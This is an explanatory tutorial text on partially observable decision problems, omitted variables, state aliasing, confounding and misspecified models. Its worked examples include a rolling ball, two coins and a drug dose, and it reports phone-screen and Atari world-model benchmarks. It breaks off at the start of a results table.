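# Learned models and the variables their sensors leave out

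## States, observations and what a model can be wrong about

Many machine-learning systems contain a learned model of their surroundings, which is a function fitted to recorded data that predicts what will happen next from sensor measurements. Sensors measure only part of what matters. A camera misses whatever is behind a wall, and a hospital record lacks the symptoms that nobody wrote down. Engineers call such situations partially observable. The practical questions are how much of the missing information a system can infer, and what errors its model will have where it cannot.

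Suppose a ball rolls along a straight track at 1 metre a second, and a sensor reports only its position. When the sensor reads 2 metres, the ball may be moving left or right, so a second later it could be at either 1 metre or 3 metres.

The state of the world is everything about it at a moment that affects what happens next. The ball's state is its position and velocity (+1 for rightward motion, −1 for leftward). An observation is what the sensor outputs at a moment, here the number 2. The observation channel is the mapping, possibly noisy, from states to observations. This channel copies the position and drops the velocity, so velocity is an omitted variable, meaning a part of the state that affects the outcome but that the current observation does not determine.

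Position and velocity together have the Markov property, which means that once both are known, no fact about the past improves the prediction. Position alone lacks this property. Suppose that balls come from the two sides equally often. A ball at 2 metres then has probability 1/2 of being at 3 metres a second later. If we also know that it was at 1 metre a second ago, the probability becomes 1. The earlier position helps because it reveals the ball's velocity, which the present reading leaves out. If gusts of wind could turn the ball round, the state would have to include the wind as well.

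The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent (the program or robot that acts) observes or remembers, and a world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Either can take just the latest observation or a longer stretch of history as input. This choice is decisive for the ball because subtracting one reading from another taken a second later gives its velocity, which a single reading can't provide.

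The Atari 2600 game Pong, a version of table tennis, is a real example. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that a single screen shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not their velocity, and the best place for the paddle depends on the ball's direction of travel. The full state of an Atari game is the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which the player never sees. The Deep Q-Network, an influential game-playing system of that year, took the last four screens as its input. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify a game, among the 49 its developers had studied, that stayed partially observable with four screens. Blackjack, which was not among the 49, would have stayed partially observable because the dealer's cards are hidden.

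### The decision process, component by component

The standard formal description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) build it from six components in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, and the ball can illustrate each one.

- S is a finite set of states. Each state of the ball is a position on the track paired with one of the two velocities.
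- A is a finite set of actions. Let the agent either wait or tap the ball, where a tap is meant to reverse the ball's direction.
- T is the transition function. For each state and action it gives a probability distribution over next states. If a tap works nine times in ten, then tapping a right-moving ball at 2 metres leads to a left-moving ball at 1 metre with probability 0.9, and to a right-moving ball at 3 metres with probability 0.1.
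- R is the reward function, the expected immediate reward for taking a given action in a given state. Let the agent earn one point for any action while the ball is at 3 metres.
- Ω is a finite set of observations, here the positions.
- O is the observation function. For each action and the state that results from it, O gives a probability distribution over observations. The ball's sensor puts probability 1 on the true position, whatever the velocity.

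The first four components form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state. The agent may be uncertain about what an action will do, but not about the present state. Adding Ω and O removes that certainty, which lowers the agent's chance of success in the ball example. An agent that wants the ball at 3 metres in one second should wait if the ball is moving right and tap it if it is moving left. If the agent observes the velocity, it succeeds with probability 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. A policy that uses only the position must treat both cases alike, and it succeeds half the time whether it waits or taps.

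Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the dynamics and ask how best to act. An agent with such a model can condense its history into a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. A learner has neither the transition function T nor the observation function O, and often has no list of the states. It must fit its world model to recorded observations and actions.

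The framework comes from control engineering. Åström (1965) set out the general problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and operations researchers developed it further before it reached artificial intelligence. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) gave the name perceptual aliasing to cases where an agent's internal representation confuses different states of the world. They showed that it could lead the learning algorithms of the time away from the best policy.

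In Whitehead and Ballard's work, the agent partly controlled the channel. Their block-moving program received 20 bits at a time. Most of the bits described whatever two movable markers pointed at, and a few described the scene as a whole. A block without a marker could affect only those few general bits, so the same arrangement of blocks could produce different inputs depending on where the markers were. The system could not handle a task in which a decision depended on three blocks at once. Which variables are omitted can therefore depend on the agent's earlier actions, which is also why O takes the action as an argument.

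### Scoring a prediction

Models that output probabilities are usually scored by log loss. If the model gave probability q to what then happened, its log loss is log₂(1/q), in bits. A model that gives probability 1/2 to "3 metres" has a loss of 1 bit when the ball arrives there. If it gives "3 metres" probability 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits when the ball goes right and 3.32 bits when it goes left. A model that gives probability 0 to the actual outcome has an infinite loss.

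Entropy is the smallest average log loss that any assignment of probabilities can reach, and the true frequencies are the assignment that reaches it. For outcomes x with true probabilities p(x) the formula is

H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

When left and right are equally frequent, H is 1 bit. When three balls in four go right, H is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.811 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities q in place of p:

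D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

If three balls in four go right and the model assigns that a probability of one half, the divergence D is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.189 bits. Entropy and divergence add up to the expected log loss, here 0.811 + 0.189 = 1 bit. The divergence is zero only when the model's distribution q equals the true distribution p. It is also asymmetric. If the true frequency is one half and the model's probability is three quarters, the divergence is 0.208 bits.

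Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which depends on the model's input. With equal numbers of balls from each side, the next position has an entropy of 1 bit for a model that receives only the current position and 0 bits for one that also receives the velocity. If the training loss levels off at 1 bit, we can't tell from that number alone whether the ball moves randomly or the sensor leaves out a variable.

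### Seeing an action and taking it

Some omitted variables also distort what a model learns about the effects of actions. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both the action taken and its outcome. *Introduction to statistical causal inference*, a set of online notes, gives an everyday example in which people who eat more apples may have less heart disease because they eat better in general. Suppose that half the population eats well, and that 80 percent of these people eat apples, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Suppose also that 10 percent of the people who eat well and 30 percent of the others get heart disease, and that apples have no effect on it. A survey that leaves out diet will then find heart disease in 14 percent of apple eaters and 26 percent of everyone else.

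Those two figures come from conditioning, which means looking at people who were observed eating apples or going without. Intervening means setting the variable oneself, for instance by giving apples to people picked at random. In that case, 20 percent of people get heart disease, whether or not they are given apples. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the observed rate P(illness | apples) is 0.14, while the rate under intervention P(illness | do(apples)) is 0.20. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that every causal inference rests on assumptions, and the survey has no column showing whether apple eaters differ in diet.

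The ball's velocity becomes a confounder if the person who tapped the balls in the recorded data could see which way they were rolling and tapped accordingly.

### Omission, noise, scarce data and discarded data

A ball model that predicts badly may do so for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched. The equations of linear control theory, as Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, sets them out, keep some of these reasons visibly apart:

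next state = A × state + B × control + process disturbance

measurement = C × state + measurement error

(A and B in these equations are matrices, unrelated to the set of actions above.) For the ball, C is the row (1, 0), which multiplies the position by one and the velocity by zero, so the measurement omits the velocity. Eliminating the measurement error or reducing the process disturbance, the world's random push on the state, does not change this.

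Noise enters through the measurement error. Suppose the position sensor is typically off by 10 centimetres. Averaging a hundred such sensors with independent errors, all read at the same instant, would fix the position to about 1 centimetre but would not reveal which way the ball was moving. Kaelbling and colleagues give examples of both noise and missing information. Their office robot sometimes gets a reading at a T-junction that looks like an L-junction, and a second look may correct the error. In their corridor of four squares, three squares always produce the same observation, so looking again from the same spot cannot tell them apart.

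A variable can be recorded even when the noise is severe. Hausknecht and Stone made a version of Pong in which each screen is blank with probability 0.5. The ball's position still counts as recorded, because about half the screens show it.

Scarce data is a fault of the sample, not the sensor. If the log contains four balls and three went right, although both directions are equally frequent in the long run, a model that copies the recorded frequencies gives "right" a probability of 3/4. Its expected loss is 1.208 bits, the sum of 1 bit of entropy and the 0.208 bits of divergence calculated above. After ten thousand balls, the estimate will typically be within half a percentage point of the true probability, and the divergence will be almost zero. The 1 bit of entropy remains because each row of the longer log still holds a single position reading and lacks the same variable.

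The distinction between scarce data and omission is less sharp than this suggests. Åström notes that a controller's designer can treat the unknown constants of a process as extra state variables that keep the same value from one step to the next. Not knowing a constant, such as the friction of the track, is then formally the same as not knowing part of the state. The two still differ in practice. The friction is the same for all the balls, so a suitable record of each one adds evidence about it, but each ball has its own direction, and the directions of the last thousand give no information about the next.

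Discarded data is a fault of the model. Suppose the log holds two readings per ball, a second apart, and the model uses only the later one. Its loss stays at 1 bit although the input would allow 0, and neither better sensors nor more balls will help. The Deep Q-Network had a built-in limit of this sort. Hausknecht and Stone explain that it could not master a game that required the player to remember an event more than four screens back, even though the console had displayed the event. Fitting a larger model, or one with a longer memory, to the same log tests for discarded data. If the loss on fresh data falls, the log held information that the first model did not use. A loss that stays the same is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because the larger model may also have failed to use it.

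The boundary between sensor and model is partly a matter of convention. Hausknecht and Stone's network received each game screen as a single-channel image of 84 by 84 pixels, after preprocessing. Any detail lost in preprocessing is missing from the network's input, and no change to the network's layers or memory can recover it. An engineer who can alter the whole pipeline can treat that detail as discarded data and recover it by passing on a larger image.

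## When two situations look the same to the learner

State aliasing occurs when two situations give a model the same input although their futures differ. For example, a ball that the sensor reads at 1 metre and then at 2 is rolling right, while one that it reads at 3 metres and then at 2 is rolling left. A model that receives only the latest reading must make the same prediction for both. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a paper on programs that predict phone screens, defines state aliasing in terms of histories.

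P(h, a) is the probability distribution of the next observation after history h when the agent sets the next action to a. Two histories h and h′ are observationally equal if they end in the same observation. They are predictively equal if P(h, a) = P(h′, a) for every action a in the set under consideration. State aliasing occurs when two histories are observationally equal but not predictively equal, so histories that end in the same observation are aliased if P(h, a) and P(h′, a) differ for at least one action in the set.

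Whether two situations are aliased depends on which actions the agent can take. If it could only catch the ball and hold it still, the next reading would be 2 metres for both balls, so there would be no aliasing. Aliasing arises when the agent can also wait. Similarly, suppose two phone users have copied different words and then opened the same blank note. Typing a letter has the same effect on both phones, but pasting adds a different word to each note.

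This definition covers only the next step. If both phones show the home screen instead, no single tap reveals which word is on the clipboard, because opening the notes app produces a blank note either way. The difference appears only after a second action. A model for planning several steps ahead therefore needs a stricter test, which compares what happens after action sequences of every length.

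### The cost of a shared prediction

Aliasing puts a floor under the log loss. Take all the cases with a given observation and action, and suppose that a fraction w of them come from history A, with true next-observation distribution P_A, and the rest from history B, with distribution P_B. The model has to use one distribution q for all of them. Compared with a model that can tell the histories apart and predicts perfectly, its average extra loss is

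w D(P_A‖q) + (1 − w) D(P_B‖q).

Let m = w P_A + (1 − w) P_B, which is the distribution of outcomes in the pooled cases. Writing out the logarithms and rearranging gives

extra loss = w D(P_A‖m) + (1 − w) D(P_B‖m) + D(m‖q).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = m. The best shared prediction is therefore the pooled distribution, and the first two terms are a cost that no amount of training removes. Their sum is the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two futures, which also equals

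H(m) − w H(P_A) − (1 − w) H(P_B).

The error floor is positive whenever the two distributions differ and both histories occur. The derivation does not depend on the type of model, so a larger network with the same input has the same floor.

If the agent waits, each ball's history determines its next position, so H(P_A) and H(P_B) are zero and the information lost by pooling the two situations equals the entropy of the pooled outcomes. This is 1 bit when both directions are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when 90 percent of the balls are moving right.

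Tapping gives a smaller divergence because the two futures overlap. A tap reverses the ball nine times in ten, so even a model that knows the direction has a loss of 0.47 bits. If equal numbers of balls come from each side, the pooled outcomes still have an entropy of 1 bit, and aliasing accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits.

If a model outputs a single number and trains on squared error, its best prediction is the average of the outcomes. When both directions are equally frequent, that average is 2 metres, but the ball is never there a second later. When 90 percent of the balls move right, the prediction becomes 2.8 metres, which also never occurs.

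### Missing information and model error

The divergence above belongs to one observation and one action. Averaged over everything that happens in the data, it becomes the information gap, which *The GUI Is Not the State* defines as

G = H(next observation | observation, action) − H(next observation | history, action).

For balls with an earlier reading, and with both directions equally likely, G is 1 bit if the agent always waits. If it waits half the time and taps the other half, regardless of direction, G is the average of 1 and 0.53, about 0.77 bits.

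Because G is an average, it can be small even when some predictions are badly wrong. If one situation in a hundred is ambiguous by 1 bit and the rest are clear, G is only 0.01 bits. G also leaves out anything the history does not reveal. When a ball's first reading is 2 metres, there is no earlier reading to use, so G is zero for such balls even though the missing velocity still adds 1 bit of uncertainty.

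The same paper proves that a model's total loss splits cleanly. Let U be any extra input computed from the history and the action, such as the previous position. Then

loss = H(next observation | history, action) + missing information + model error.

The missing information is the part of the gap that remains after the model receives U. The model error is the average divergence between the true distribution given the model's input and the distribution the model predicts.

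The earlier model, trained on only four balls, gave "right" a probability of 3/4. Its expected loss was 1.208 bits, of which 1 bit was missing information and 0.208 was model error. Adding the previous position to its input provides enough information to determine the direction. If the model's predictions stay the same, however, its loss is still 1.208 bits, all of which is now model error. Extra input helps only if the model can use it, and the model beats the best possible predictor without that input only when missing information and model error add up to less than G.

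### Which omissions are harmless

Sensors leave out more variables than anyone could model, but most of these omissions do no harm. The ball's colour, for example, doesn't affect where it rolls. A variable can be left out if, given the model's other inputs, knowing it wouldn't improve any relevant prediction. This includes variables that affect the outcome but duplicate information the model already has, such as a second position reading in inches.

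Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, develop this idea to help build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. A simulation of a robot's surroundings could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. But the robot affects the world only through its actions and learns about it only through the outcomes it observes. If two simulations give the same probabilities for every sequence of outcomes under every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however capable. A world model therefore needs only the variables that affect what the agent observes, in enough detail to reproduce their behaviour.

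One way to find such a model is to merge states. Two states can be merged if, for every action, both have the same probability of producing each outcome and of leading into each group of merged states. Researchers call this bisimulation.

Whether a model can leave out the ball's velocity depends on the task. Suppose the agent observes only whether the ball is at an odd or an even metre mark, and scores a point when it is at an odd one. Away from the ends of the track, a ball at an even mark is at an odd mark a second later, whichever way it was rolling and whether or not a tap succeeded. The model can therefore merge all even positions into one state and all odd positions into another, and make no errors without tracking velocity. If the agent instead scores only when the ball is at 3 metres, direction matters. When the agent waits, a right-moving ball at 2 metres scores a second later and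 a left-moving one does not, so the two can no longer share a state. An engineer who reused the odd-and-even model for this task could not fix it with more training, because its states do not include the ball's direction.

In Rosas and colleagues' framework, outcomes can include the reward as well as the observations. A model that reproduces all these outcomes will work for any agent with the same sensors and actions, but it may keep details that a particular task doesn't require.

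An agent usually cannot see the state directly, so it needs a summary of its history. A sufficient state is a summary that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. In the smallest sufficient state representation, each state is a group of histories, and two histories belong to the same group exactly when they give the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. This representation is minimal in the sense that any other sufficient summary determines which group the history belongs to.

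When the agent observes only the ball's position, the minimal state is that position together with the ball's direction, which can be "left", "right" or "not yet known". The direction is unknown only at the first reading, because the second always shows which way the ball went. After that, the agent can forget all the earlier positions. A tap that failed five seconds ago makes no difference to the future once the agent knows the ball's current position and direction.

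Rosas and colleagues call the model built from these groups the ε-transducer and prove that every model whose state contains only information from the past reduces to it by merging. Two engineers who started from quite different descriptions of the same surroundings would therefore end up with the same minimal predictive model, apart from the labels. However, if models also track variables the agent could not infer, merging may leave them at different sizes, with no further merging possible. Allowing negative "probabilities" can shrink these models further, but nobody can run the result as a simulation by sampling its states.

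Rosas and colleagues use a card-playing robot to show that an agent's sensors can leave out a lot without harm, but also that it is easy to leave out too much. The robot sees the top card of a thirteen-card deck, distinguishes only red from black, and can either move that card to the back or shuffle. The deck has 13! arrangements, about 6.2 billion, but once the colours are known, the numbers and suits don't help predict which colours the robot will see after either action. Rosas and colleagues therefore reduce the state to a count of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² values. These counts are enough to predict the next colour on a first pass through the deck. After thirteen moves without a shuffle, the first card is on top again and the colours repeat in order, so exact prediction at longer range also requires their sequence. There are at most 16,383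 sequences of up to thirteen colours, still far fewer than the 6.2 billion arrangements of the deck.

The order matters sooner if the robot can also bring the back card to the top, an action that Rosas and colleagues consider when they discuss running models backwards. The card the robot has just put away can then return immediately. Adding an action can therefore make a harmless omission harmful, even when the world and the sensor stay the same.

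All of this concerns exact equality between futures, but a learner with a finite log can only estimate whether two futures are equal. Merging states that are only similar introduces errors into the simulation. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to later work.

### A test on phone screens

*The GUI Is Not the State* includes a benchmark, StateAliasBench, made up entirely of aliased situations. A graphical user interface (GUI) world model predicts the next screen from the current one and a proposed action, so a program that operates a phone can preview the result of an action before taking it. The researchers tested two existing GUI world models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, without changing their parameters. Both models write code that a browser renders as the predicted screen.

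Each test item is a pair of runs in real Android apps. The two runs reach the same screen with a different hidden variable, and the same next action then has different results. There are four kinds:

- Files. One run confirms moving a file and the other cancels. Both return to the same search box, and the next action is to search for the file.
- Clipboard. The runs copy different text and open the same blank note. The next action is to paste.
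- Ordered lists. The runs queue the same songs in different orders and return to the same "Now Playing" screen. The next action opens the queue.
- Timers. The runs start timers that will end at different times, then show the same date and time settings. The next action is to wait and open the notification panel.

The benchmark has 800 pairs, 200 of each kind, built from 25 scenarios that vary these basic patterns. The researchers checked that the complete request sent to each model, including the prompt, was identical within every pair. They also replayed one pair from each scenario three times, for 150 runs, and got the same results each time. Chance is therefore unlikely to have produced the different outcomes, rather than the hidden variable.

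A pair counts as correct only if the model predicts both results correctly. Fixed rules, rather than a language model judge, determine whether the rendered screen shows the right content. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs, with Code2World first and gWorld second.

| Input besides the current screen and action | Files | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
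| Raw history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| True hidden state | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 |
| State recovered from history | 80 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 71.5 / 68 | 81 / 86.5 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design. The two runs in each pair have the same input but require different outputs, so a model that returns one output for each input can be right about at most one of them, or 50 percent of single runs. For files, where the answer is either "present" or "absent", always giving the same answer could reach 50 percent. Code2World got 29 percent and gWorld 42 percent, so some of their errors must have come from how they drew the screen rather than from the missing variable.

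The second row is more informative because the models received the raw history, the complete record of earlier screens and actions. By the loss split above, this input leaves no missing information relative to the history. Yet averaged over the four kinds, Code2World got only about 13 percent of pairs right and gWorld 15 percent. The clipboard accounted for nearly all of Code2World's correct pairs and about three quarters of gWorld's. The extra input also lowered some scores. Code2World's fell from 29 to 12 percent on single file runs, and gWorld's fell from about 16 to 1 percent on single timer runs.

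The necessary information was in the record. A separate model with 2 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 2,538 labelled histories, recovered the hidden state exactly in 88.63 percent of runs. The failures with raw history were therefore mostly model error. Both world models predict from a single screen by design, and a model trained on long histories might do much better. The result shows that simply attaching a history to the input of such a model is a poor repair. (What history can recover in general is the subject of a later section.)

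In the tests with the true state, the researchers' interface told the world model the state (for example, that a certain word was on the clipboard), worked out what the action would do in that state, and described the result in a form suited to the model. A high score therefore shows that the model can depict a consequence it has been told about, which is easier than deducing the consequence from the state. The improvement in score from raw history to true state measures the value of the interface as well as that of the missing variable.

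The recovered-state results have the same limitation. They are also limited because the model that recovers the state receives an instruction naming the kind of variable to look for, such as the contents of the clipboard or the order of a playlist, so it does not have to discover which kinds matter. With that instruction, it did fairly well, recovering the state in 79.75 percent of cases when the researchers moved the tests to other applications and in about 85 percent when they lengthened the histories or added similar but irrelevant events.

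The world models depended on the state they received. The researchers compared two versions of the recovery model, both of which passed the recovered state to Code2World. The final predictions were right 91.63 percent of the time on the 621 pairs where both versions recovered the state correctly, and never right on the 73 pairs where both got it wrong.

StateAliasBench contains only aliased situations, so it doesn't measure how common they are. Results on AndroidWorld, a general benchmark of phone tasks, give a rough idea of how much the repair helps in ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 56.03 percent of the AndroidWorld tasks alone, 58.62 percent with Code2World's predictions, and 60.34 percent when those predictions also used the recovered state. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B completed 41.38, 44.83 and 47.41 percent in the same three conditions.

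The paper also reports these last improvements as relative gains of 66.4 and 74.8 percent, but it calculates those figures by dividing by the small gain from adding the world model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the recovered state turned three failures into successes and caused no new failures. Those three tasks account for 2.58 percentage points, so GPT-5.4's gain of 1.72 points amounts to two tasks. Three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight, so these results could reflect either a real but modest benefit or luck.

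### The cost for an agent without memory

A wrong prediction does harm when an agent acts on it. For example, a robot might move between two corridors that look identical to its camera. The door is on the left in the first corridor and on the right in the second. If the robot goes through the door, it earns a point and enters the other corridor. If it turns the wrong way, it loses a point and stays where it is.

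This example is adapted, with an invented setting, from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). They asked how well an agent can do with a memoryless policy, one that chooses an action from the current observation alone. As is usual in this field, they discounted later payoffs, multiplying a payoff t steps away by γ^t for some number γ below one. Here γ is 0.9.

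A robot that could tell the corridors apart would earn a point at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A memoryless robot with a fixed rule must always turn left or always turn right. If it starts in the first corridor and always turns left, it earns one point, arrives in the second corridor and turns the wrong way forever, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Tossing a coin at each step gives an expected total of 0. A robot that remembers its last turn and alternates gets at least 8, because at worst only its first turn is wrong.

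For payoffs of plus or minus R, Singh and colleagues calculate that the best fixed rule loses 2γR/(1 − γ), and they stress that raising R can make this loss as large as one likes. That is partly a matter of units, since R also multiplies the best possible total. The loss is always 2γ times that total, or 1.8 times in this example. More surprisingly, with aliasing a random rule can be better than every fixed one, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent sees the state, some fixed rule is always at least as good as any random one.

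The robot cannot improve on the coin by favouring one side, although the ball's predictor did better when 90 percent of the balls went right. Suppose the robot turns left with probability p. It leaves the first corridor with probability p at each step and the second with probability 1 − p, so in the long run it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the first corridor, where left is correct, and a fraction p in the second. Its average payoff per step is then 4p(1 − p) − 1, which is zero at p = 1/2 and negative everywhere else. At p = 0.9, for example, it is −0.64. The more the robot favours left, the more time it spends in the corridor where left is wrong. The robot's policy determines how often the same camera image comes from each corridor, whereas the predictor's forecasts did not affect how many balls came from each side.

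Aliasing can also distort what an agent learns about places it can tell apart. Singh and colleagues analysed a standard learning rule, TD(0), which estimates the value of an observation from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. Suppose two halls give no reward themselves, but one leads to a corridor with a reward of two points and the other to an identical-looking corridor with none. TD(0) gives both halls the same value because the same camera image follows each.

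An agent that sees the state can have one policy that is best from every starting point, but an agent that can't tell two corridors apart may have no such policy. If one hall leads to the corridor with the left-hand door and another to the corridor with the right-hand door, turning left more often improves the agent's prospects from the first hall and worsens them from the second. "Optimal" therefore needs a new definition, and Singh and colleagues recommend comparing policies by their average reward per step.

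*Learning Policies with External Memory*, a later paper, cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. It also reports that memoryless policies can perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. They do badly in the corridors because the two situations require opposite actions. If both doors were on the left, the camera image would be just as ambiguous, but a robot that always turned left would collect all 10 points.

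## What a learner fits when a variable is missing

When a model cannot distinguish two situations, the best it can do is predict the pooled distribution of their outcomes. A real log contains thousands of situations, and a learner has to fit them all with one set of parameters. The result depends on which models are available to the learner.

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, and fitting it means choosing one member. For instance, a model that assumes independent coin flips has one member for each probability of heads between 0 and 1. A model is misspecified if no member matches the process that produced the data. Leaving out a variable often makes a model misspecified, because the outcomes depend on something that no member includes.

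### The closest model

The entropy part of the expected log loss is the same for every member of the family, so the member with the smallest expected loss is also the closest model, meaning the one with the smallest divergence from the truth.

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the member of a model family that gives the recorded data the highest probability, and therefore the lowest average log loss. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that this choice converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate, even if every member of the family is wrong. The limit is the member closest to the true distribution, but it may still be wrong about any particular quantity of interest.

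A Bayesian learner instead gives every member a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. The revised distribution is the posterior. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two heads probabilities, 0.3 and 0.6, and initially treats them as equally likely. The closer one is 0.6, with a divergence of 0.029 bits per flip compared with 0.126 for 0.3. If 50 of the first 100 flips are heads, the posterior odds are 794 to 1 in favour of 0.6. If 500 of the first 1,000 are heads, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1, so the learner is almost certain that the coin favours heads even though half the flips were tails.

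This happens because the posterior compares the members only with each other. A member with a probability near 1 fits much better than the others but could still fit badly.

The learner does not always settle on a single answer. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that may have several members, and need not converge within it. A learner that considers only 0.4 and 0.6 for the fair coin has this problem, because the two are equally far from the truth. A surplus of 30 heads over tails, which is ordinary in 1,000 flips, gives odds of about 190,000 to 1 for 0.6, and the same surplus of tails gives the same odds for 0.4. As the flips continue, the learner swings between near-certainty in one wrong answer and near-certainty in the other.

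*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates at a single point, without assuming that the model is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) treats families that a finite list of parameters can't describe, and finds that the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

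These results apply to learners that find the best-fitting model in their class or compute the exact posterior. A neural network may stop training at a worse model, so the closest model is the best it can reach. Closeness is also an average over the data, so it depends on which situations the log contains and who chose the actions in them. The next section covers this dependence.

### When the missing variable changes a slope

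For a linear model, a short calculation gives the closest model exactly. Suppose an outcome y depends on a recorded variable x and an unrecorded variable u:

y = b x + c u + noise,

where the noise is uncorrelated with x. A learner that has only x fits the line y = a + βx by making the average squared error as small as possible. (If the model assumes normally distributed errors of constant size, this also minimises log loss.) At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with x, since otherwise a small change in the slope would reduce it further. This means that cov(x, y − βx) = 0, so β = cov(x, y)/var(x). Substituting the true equation for y gives

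fitted slope = b + c · cov(x, u)/var(x).

The ratio at the end is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of u from x. It measures how much u tends to rise when x is one unit higher.

Let x be the dose of a drug, u the severity of the illness and y a recovery score. Each unit of the drug adds 1 point to the score (b = 1), and each unit of severity takes away 3 (c = −3). Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so each extra unit of the drug goes with half a unit of extra severity. The fitted slope is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps patients.

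Two groups of patients are enough to produce this reversal. The first group has severity 0, gets no drug and scores 0. The second has severity 1, gets 2 units of the drug and scores 2 − 3 = −1. If there is no noise, a line with slope −0.5 fits both groups perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule out this error. More data doesn't rule it out either, because a million more patients from the same two groups would give the same line.

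The slope of −0.5 is right for predicting how the next patient of the same doctors will do, because their patients on larger doses do recover less well. But it is wrong for predicting the effect of changing the dose, since raising every patient's dose by one unit would raise the scores by 1 point rather than lower them by 0.5.

The earlier survey of apple eaters follows the same formula, with b = 0 for the apples and c = −20 percentage points for eating well. Good diets were 60 percentage points more common among apple eaters, so the ratio is 0.6. The formula gives −20 × 0.6 = −12 points, the gap the survey found.

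The fitted slope equals b only if u has no effect or is uncorrelated with x. Sometimes common knowledge is enough to work out the direction of the bias. For example, if we know that severe illness slows recovery and that sicker patients get more of the drug, we can conclude that the drug's true effect is better than −0.5, but not by how much.

Usually x tracks only part of u, and the rest of u ends up in the remaining error, whose variance is

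var(noise) + c² (var(u) − cov(x, u)²/var(x)).

If the doctors chose doses at random, the covariance would be zero and the learner would fit the correct slope of 1. Severity would still affect the scores, but the learner would treat its entire effect as noise.

### When the missing variable looks like chance

Suppose someone picks one of two coins each morning, with equal probability, and flips it five times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The log lists the flips but not which coin produced them. A learner that assumes independent flips will fit a heads probability of 0.5, since half of all the flips are heads in the long run.

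That figure is right for a single flip taken at random from the log, but it gives the wrong probabilities for whole days. The model gives five heads in a row a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. The true probability is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, which is 29.5 percent. The number of heads in a day has a variance of 1.25 under the model, but the true variance is 4.45. A gambler who used the model would greatly underestimate the chance of a very good or very bad day, and checking the overall frequency of heads would not reveal the error.

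The model's error estimate is also too small. After 1,000 days, the usual formula for independent flips puts the typical error in the estimate of 0.5 at 0.7 percentage points. The real figure is 1.3, because five flips of the same coin carry less information about the long-run frequency than five independent flips would. White showed that standard statistical tests are invalid under misspecification for this kind of reason, and offered valid replacements and tests for detecting misspecification. The replacements correct the error bars around 0.5, but the model still treats the flips as independent.

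How much of the uncertainty about a flip comes from the coins themselves, and how much from not seeing which coin is in use? Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, give a formula for this split, which for an observation o and an action a is

total variance = average variance within each state + variance of the average outcome between states.

The first term is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the state. The second arises because the learner can't tell apart states with different average outcomes, and the paper calls it "purely an artifact of perception". If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the first flip of the day has a total variance of 0.25. Each coin has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16, nearly two thirds of the total, would disappear if the learner could see which coin was being flipped.

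This split depends on what counts as part of the state. If a camera measured how fast a coin was spinning as it left the thumb, the way it landed might be predictable, and some of the 0.09 would then move to the second term. An outcome is therefore random only relative to some description of the world, and it may be predictable from a more detailed one.

An analyst can sometimes tell from the log that a variable is missing. In the two-coin data, the probability of heads is 0.82 after one head and 0.90 after four, so the log will contain far more long runs than a fair coin would produce. But if the person picked a coin at random before every flip, the results would be independent, with a 0.5 probability of heads. No analysis of those results could then distinguish the two coins from a single fair coin, however long the log.

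### Missing variables in Atari games

STORI is a benchmark that adds several kinds of uncertainty to Atari games. Barsainyan and colleagues used it to test DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a world model and use it to train their policies. In one group of tests, they hid parts of the game from the agents. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps in each version of a game. The table gives average scores over three training runs, first with the normal screen and then with part of the game hidden.

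| Game | What was hidden | DreamerV3 | STORM |
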